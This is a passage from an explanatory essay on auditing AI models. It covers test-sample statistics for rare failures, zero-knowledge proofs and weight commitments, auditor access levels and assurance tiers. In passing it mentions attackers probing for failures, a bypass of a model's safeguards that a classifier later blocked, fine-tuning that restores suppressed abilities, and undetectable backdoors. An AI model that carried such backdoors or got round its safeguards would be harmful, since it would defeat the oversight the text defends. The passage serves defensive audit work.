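Safety audits often look for rare failures, where an error of 2 percentage points would be far too large. If all 6,623 tests pass, the auditor can say with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.07%. A service that handles 10 million requests a day could still fail on nearly 7,000 of them. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, the auditor would need about 4.6 million tests without a failure.

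All these figures assume that the test cases come from the same population as the requests the system receives in use. If a tenth of customers write in Hindi and the auditor draws only English requests, the result doesn't cover the Hindi ones. People who want to misuse a system keep trying requests until something works, rather than choosing them at random, so they may find even a one-in-a-million failure.

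### What a commitment adds to a test

Without a commitment, a test result applies to whatever model the auditor had at the time. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to tie results to one exact model. The developer runs a private model on a set of test cases and produces a zero-knowledge proof for each answer. Every proof contains the same hash of the weights, so nobody can assemble a good score from the best answers of several models. The developer can combine the proofs into one that shows only the final score.

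A customer who doubts a reply can challenge the provider to prove that a model with the same hash produced it. South and colleagues suggest challenging replies at random or when they look suspicious. Proving a single output from a language model with 250,000 weights took them 46 minutes, but FlashProve has since made the idea practical for much larger models. A more basic limit remains, because a certificate of this kind is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", as South and colleagues put it.

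A commitment also exposes silent changes. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026, after a suspension, with a new classifier that blocked a known way around its safeguards in over 99% of cases. Some users thought the model itself had become worse. According to paddo, outside testers took a day to work out that the weights were the same and that the classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

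Outside tests can make such an explanation plausible, but they can't prove that two sets of weights are identical. Matching subtree roots from before and after the suspension could have proved it, if the developer had published them and customers had been able to check them against the live system. An auditor could list on a certificate the roots it applies to, so that when a root changes, readers can see immediately which results need to be rechecked.

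Commitments also make later contradictions provable. Suppose the developer reports in March that its model refuses 98% of a certain kind of dangerous request. In October, a researcher tests the model and finds that it refuses 60%. The developer might reply that the researcher had a different version or system prompt. If the developer committed to a root in March, an independent party can check that reply by reloading the March weights, prompt and filters, verifying them against the root, and repeating both tests. This also helps the developer if the researcher did use the wrong version.

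This works only if the developer has kept the files and salts, and the auditor has a right to see or run them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes lasting access to the same model as important for repeating evaluations and for stopping developers from publishing only their best runs. A root doesn't provide that access, but the evaluator can use it to check a developer's claim that a model is the same one.

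### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than a model's answers to queries. They want auditors to have white-box access, which means being able to inspect the weights and intermediate values and train the model further. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to information such as code, training data and the developer's test results.

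Their main argument is that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave. The sample of 6,623 cases relies on one such assumption, that real requests come from a known population. An auditor with the weights can instead search for the worst case by calculating which small changes to an input push the model towards a harmful answer. This can find failures in strings of text that no person would think to type. The auditor can also give the model a little extra training, which can bring back dangerous abilities that the developer had only suppressed.

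An auditor can do almost none of this with layer 40 alone. Calculating how an input affects the answer and training the model further both require all 80 layers. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of weights is unlikely to pose much of a security risk. A developer can therefore easily offer layer 40, but an auditor shouldn't accept it in place of deeper access.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, in theory, whoever trains certain kinds of model can hide behaviour that no practical test will find, even when the tester has a complete description of the model.

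*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends more limited access. It treats queries as the minimum for an informative audit and argues that they work on any type of model, expose less of the developer's property, and produce evidence of how the actual system behaves. That evidence matters here because an auditor who studies only the weights cannot tell whether someone has switched off a filter.

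Waiwitlikhit and colleagues would limit access further. They want an audit to release only the agreed results, partly because the two sides often can't find a third party they both trust with trade secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs suit this aim, but they don't suit an open-ended search in which each question depends on the previous findings.

Charnock and colleagues recommend matching evaluators' access to the stakes. Evaluators might need only queries and basic information for a minor update, but could need full access to a model's internals if its abilities have jumped sharply. The paper also counts time as part of access, and notes that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A commitment doesn't give evaluators more time, but one who runs out can later continue on what is provably the same model.

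The risk of leaks is a real objection to deep access, but there are ways to reduce it. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own programs on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or having them work in secure rooms on the developer's premises. In both arrangements the developer chooses which model to load, so a root is useful there too:

| What the auditor has | What it can do | What a commitment adds |
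|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Test answers to chosen requests | With a proof or an enclave, a link between the results and one exact system |
| Layer 40 | Compare it with an earlier or public version | Evidence that the layer belongs to the March model |
| All the weights, in a secure room | Search for worst cases, study the internals and train the model further | A check that the model in the room is the committed one |
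| Code, data and internal test results | Trace problems to their causes | Evidence that the files existed in March and nobody has changed them since |

Brundage and colleagues also use cryptographic evidence to supplement broad access rather than replace it. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest relies on queries and limited internal information, takes a few weeks to a few months, and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. From the second level up, auditors verify that the models they examine are the ones in service. Only the two highest levels, which cost several million dollars a year, include cryptographic records of training, and they combine these with full access to the models.

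The highest level is meant to work even if a company actively tries to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in well-studied cryptographic algorithms among the few things it can't detect. This was a remote worry when they published the list in January 2026, but it became a practical one in December.
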